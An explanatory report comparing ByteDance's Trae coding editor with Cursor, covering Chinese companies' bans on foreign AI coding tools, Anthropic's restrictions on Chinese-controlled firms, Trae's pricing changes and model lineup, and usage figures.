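On 28 May 2025, Chinese media reported that ByteDance's security and risk control department had told staff it would begin phasing out third-party AI coding tools, including Cursor and Windsurf, on 30 June because they might leak data. The department offered Trae as a replacement. TMTPost's *ByteDance to Ban Third-Party AI Coding Tools, Promotes In-House Trae IDE* (2025) calls the message an internal memo and reports that Trae would become mandatory. TAIBO's *It is said that the third-party AI development software will be disabled* (2025), which relays the news sites IT Home and Yicai, describes an email under which the tools would be phased out in batches. The message is probably genuine, since both accounts agree on the sender, the date and the reason, but neither includes a public confirmation from ByteDance and nobody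 has published the full text.

The security reason for the ban makes sense, because an engineer who asks Cursor a question sends ByteDance's code to outside companies. Trae's China edition used models that ByteDance can run on its own servers, so the same code could stay inside the company.

ByteDance also had a commercial reason for the ban. It had just started charging for Trae abroad, and its many programmers, if required to use the new product, would find its faults quickly. The reports don't show which reason mattered more.

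ByteDance was worried about its own code reaching other companies, so the memo isn't evidence of how Trae treats its users' data. When ByteDance's engineers use Trae, their data goes to their employer, but for everyone else Trae is a third-party tool. Another company could fairly ban Trae for the same reason, but the ban would be a precaution rather than a response to a known leak.

### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

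Alibaba imposed a better-documented ban a year later. It put Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on its list of high-risk software and told employees to stop using it from 10 July 2026. An insider confirmed to Caixin that employees had to uninstall Anthropic's models and agents and switch to Alibaba's own Qoder (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026).

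TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (2026) reports that Alibaba objected to concealed code in Claude Code, which developers had found by taking the tool apart. The code checked for signs of a Chinese user, such as the computer's time zone and proxy servers. An Anthropic engineer called this an experiment, begun in March, to stop account abuse and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The engineer said in The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* that stronger safeguards had since replaced it.

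In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distilling Claude on a large scale. An AI expert quoted in Chen (2026), *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*, thought this accusation and the tracking had together persuaded Alibaba that its research data could leak or be traced.

Alibaba had a stronger security case than ByteDance because it could point to specific code in one product. ByteDance's message, as reported, described a general risk and covered a whole class of tools. But both companies moved their staff to a product they sell, so TechRadar's suggestion that Alibaba was also promoting Qoder applies equally to ByteDance and Trae.

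### Whether ByteDance enforced its ban

ByteDance seems to have tolerated at least one foreign coding product since then. Five employees told the Financial Times that in 2026 the company began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance doesn't provide the access itself, and the engineers connect through VPNs, which hide their location.

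Paying for engineers' personal Claude accounts doesn't fit well with either explanation of the memo. If ByteDance were determined to keep its code from outsiders, it wouldn't normally pay for personal accounts, which it can't supervise. Nor would it pay for a rival if it were determined to promote Trae. Perhaps ByteDance relaxed the policy, or allows Claude only for work that involves no confidential code. The scheme doesn't show that engineers can use Cursor, the tool the memo named. The simplest explanation is that engineers wanted Claude badly enough for ByteDance to accommodate them.

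There are other signs that Chinese programmers prefer foreign tools. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) quotes the writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers around Hangzhou and Shanghai in January 2026. Wang found none using a Chinese coding tool, but allowed for some confirmation bias. The developers used Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity. ChinAI also translates a popular post claiming that programmers at ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu rarely used their employers' tools. The post is weak evidence, because its writer also predicted that every large Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code by the following Monday, which didn't happen.

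### How Trae competed with Cursor

Outside ByteDance, Trae had to persuade developers to switch. Like Cursor, it was built on VS Code, which helped because VS Code users already knew the layout and keyboard shortcuts of both. Trae could import settings and extensions from VS Code or Cursor, so trying it took minutes. Its interface was available in Chinese and English, and later in Japanese, according to its changelog.

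None of this would have been much reason to leave Cursor. Trae's main attraction was its price, since it offered free access to models that Cursor's subscribers paid to use.

Unlimited free use of Trae's international edition lasted about four months. ByteDance introduced a paid Pro plan in late May 2025, with the first month at $3, according to AI在线's *Trae international version launches paid subscription model* (2025). The regular price was $10 a month for 600 fast requests and unlimited slow ones, according to AI Productivity's *Trae IDE's token pricing switch in February 2026 exhausted Pro plans*. Each question used one request, regardless of length. Later in 2025, Trae added Max Mode for long tasks, which deducted fast requests based on the cost of the tokens used.

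On 24 February 2026 Trae moved its membership plans to token-based pricing, with four tiers from $3 to $100 a month, according to Trae's blog. Each plan now includes a dollar amount of model use, and every request reduces it by the cost of the tokens processed. This suits people who ask short questions, but it's expensive for anyone who runs agents, because an agent rereads files and calls the model many times. AI Productivity reports that one developer used up the Pro allowance in an ordinary working day.

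A free plan had appeared beside the four paid ones by 3 May, as CostBench's *Trae Pricing Change* (2026) recorded. By October, the price depended on where the customer lived. CostBench's *All Trae Plans & Pricing* (2026) gives these monthly prices from Trae's website on 11 October:

| Plan | United States | Elsewhere | Model use included in the US plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Not offered | $0 | None |
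| Lite | $3 | Not offered | $5 |
| Pro | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| Pro+ | $30 | $60 | $90 |
| Ultra | $100 | $200 | $400 |

The US page listed Pro at a promotional price of $0. The free plan elsewhere allows 5,000 code completions a month and limited use of Auto mode, in which Trae picks the model. A US subscriber who uses a full allowance gets model use worth 1.7 to 4 times the fee, so ByteDance is still selling at a discount. However, it may pay less than list price for the models, and many subscribers won't use their full allowance.

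A developer in the United States who needs $20 of model use a month, or about a dollar each working day, pays $10 for Trae at the regular price. Vibe Compare lists Cursor at $20 and therefore calls Trae "significantly cheaper", which is true for Americans. In Germany or India, the same developer pays $20 for either product, so Trae no longer has its original price advantage unless the free plan is enough.

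If the developer who emptied a Pro plan in a day had the current $20 allowance, twenty such days would use $400 of models. The Ultra plan includes that amount and costs $100 in the US and $200 elsewhere. Such a developer would almost certainly outgrow Cursor's $20 plan too. For teams, a customer on Cursor's forum cited prices of $40 a month for a standard seat and $120 for a premium one in the July 2026 post *Team Premium not available at checkout*. ByteDance sells Trae to companies through its enterprise arm, BytePlus.

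The China edition is free to use, and users can pay to skip the queue for cloud tasks. Token Plan lists one such plan at 99 yuan a month (about $14.50) and an unlimited one at 1,999 yuan.

### How Trae lost Claude

Trae's customers were paying partly for Claude. AI在线 featured Claude 4 in its headline about the first paid plan, and Trae announced on its blog that it had ranked first on the SWE-bench Verified test twice, once with Claude 3.7 and once with Claude 4.

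On 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled from unsupported countries such as China from using its services, wherever they operate. The rule covers any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can compel such businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that their overseas subsidiaries could use Claude to build products for the military. It also feared that they would distill Claude to improve their own models and compete with American companies.

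Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies clearly applied to Trae's Singapore company, which belongs to ByteDance. The ban also covered buying Claude through a cloud provider, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Anthropic estimated the cost to itself in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Trae told its international users on 4 November that it would no longer offer Claude. Digital Watch's *ByteDance cuts use of Claude after Anthropic blocks China access* describes a turn to "domestic alternatives", whereas KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic's Claude models* (2025) names OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek as the replacements. Trae's email confirms KrASIA's account. It lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, American models that Trae kept, alongside the Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, according to GMT8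 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025). Tencent's coding tool dropped Claude at about the same time.

Some of the confusion probably comes from ByteDance's release of Doubao-Seed-Code on 11 November, when it also announced that it had fully integrated the model into Trae. The Star's *ByteDance unveils China's most affordable AI coding agent* connects the release to the loss of Claude six days earlier and calls Trae Singapore-based, which suggests the international edition. But the model went into the China edition, which had launched without Claude. ByteDance also advertised Doubao-Seed-Code as working inside Cursor, so it was seeking customers among Cursor's users less than six months after reportedly banning Cursor internally.

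By early 2026 the international edition's built-in models were these, according to Codnaut:

- Google: Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- OpenAI: GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3
- Moonshot: Kimi K2
- DeepSeek: DeepSeek V3.1
- xAI: Grok 4

The exact list of models for December 2026 is less certain. In *Trae International Won't Update Its Models* (白德鑫, 2026), a developer who had paid for Trae Pro for a year complained in August that the overseas models were out of date and that refund requests went unanswered. The complaint appeared on a developer site run by Tencent, which sells a competing tool, but it cites forum and GitHub threads from other users. If the list had barely changed by December, Trae's subscribers were choosing among models that their makers had long since replaced.

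Trae could swap models quickly because an editor sends much the same text to any model. Losing Claude was more a commercial problem than a technical one, and ByteDance couldn't solve it by paying more, since Anthropic objected to Trae's ownership. OpenAI and Google could adopt a similar rule.

ByteDance's own models are the obvious fallback, but it has been slow to offer them abroad. When it released its Seed 2.0 models in early 2026, it said they were available in Trae, but readers of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found them only in the China edition. International users could add one by buying a separate plan from ByteDance's cloud business and entering their own access key. Trae also accepts keys for other companies' models, so subscribers can use models outside the built-in list at extra cost.

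In July 2026, two US House committees were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models and had written to Cursor about the risks, according to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other's AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that month that a model Cursor was developing with SpaceX was close to release. A model of its own would make Cursor less dependent on both Chinese developers and the American labs that sell rival coding tools.

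### How the two products stand

Trae passed one million monthly users in May 2025, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance's Trae reaches usage milestone* (2025). According to 新立场, Trae's annual report, published on 26 December, listed more than 6 million registered users worldwide and more than 1.6 million monthly active users, or roughly one account in four. Trae was less than a year old, but about 6,000 people had written code in it on more than 200 days of the year.

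These figures come from ByteDance and appear to combine both editions, so they don't show how many international users stayed after Claude became unavailable in Trae. They are also hard for outsiders to check. Some coding agents sign the changes they make to public projects, but Trae's changes appear under the developer's name, so the index entry *Trae / Trae Agent* records no detectable output.

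Trae and Cursor are difficult to compare directly because their companies publish different measures. In November 2025 Cursor announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, but ByteDance hasn't published a revenue figure for Trae. SpaceX bought Cursor in June 2026 (Orosz, 2026, *Big implications of US banning Anthropic's new model, Fable*). Both editors now belong to much larger companies that can afford to sell them cheaply for years.

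The best large study of Cursor users' opinions hardly mentions Trae. *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2026) used a language model to sort 14,714 posts from Cursor's official forum, dated August 2023 to November 2025, by topic and mood. The model's mood labels matched a human check 81% of the time. Only 416 posts compared Cursor with another product, and 290 of those were about VS Code. Trae shares a category of 91 posts with GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, so the study can't show whether developers prefer Trae or Cursor.

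People comparing Cursor with VS Code wanted their extensions and terminal to keep working and their routine to stay the same. A VS Code fork such as Trae can offer much of this. People comparing Cursor with other AI tools wrote about the choice of models, price, and how well the AI fitted into their work. Losing Claude weakened Trae on model choice, and the 2026 price changes weakened it on price.

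Cursor was also vulnerable on pricing. Of the 1,395 posts about pricing and plans, 45% were negative and 8% positive, and many users complained that they couldn't tell how fast they were using up their allowance. In the third quarter of 2025, pricing drew an especially large share of the attention that negative posts received. Trae was then still selling 600 fast requests for $10, which was easy to understand. It gave up that simple pricing in February 2026 and began to attract the same complaint.

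Privacy concerns accounted for only 1.3% of the posts. People who had refused to use Cursor over privacy would seldom post on its forum, so the figure probably understates concern among developers in general. Even so, it suggests that better data terms alone wouldn't win Trae many of Cursor's users.

By 2026 ByteDance was comparing Trae with coding agents. Kan Yang, head of solutions at BytePlus, named Claude Code and Codex as Trae's competitors at a conference in Singapore on 10 June, according to *ByteDance takes direct aim at Claude Code and Codex at SuperAI Singapore* (Chen, 2026). Both take on whole tasks, as Trae's SOLO mode does, and Anthropic said Claude Code's revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February. Developers who use agents spend less time in the editor, so a familiar VS Code layout matters less and the quality of the model matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI build their agents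 around their own newest models, while Trae's international edition has to buy OpenAI's models and can't buy Anthropic's.
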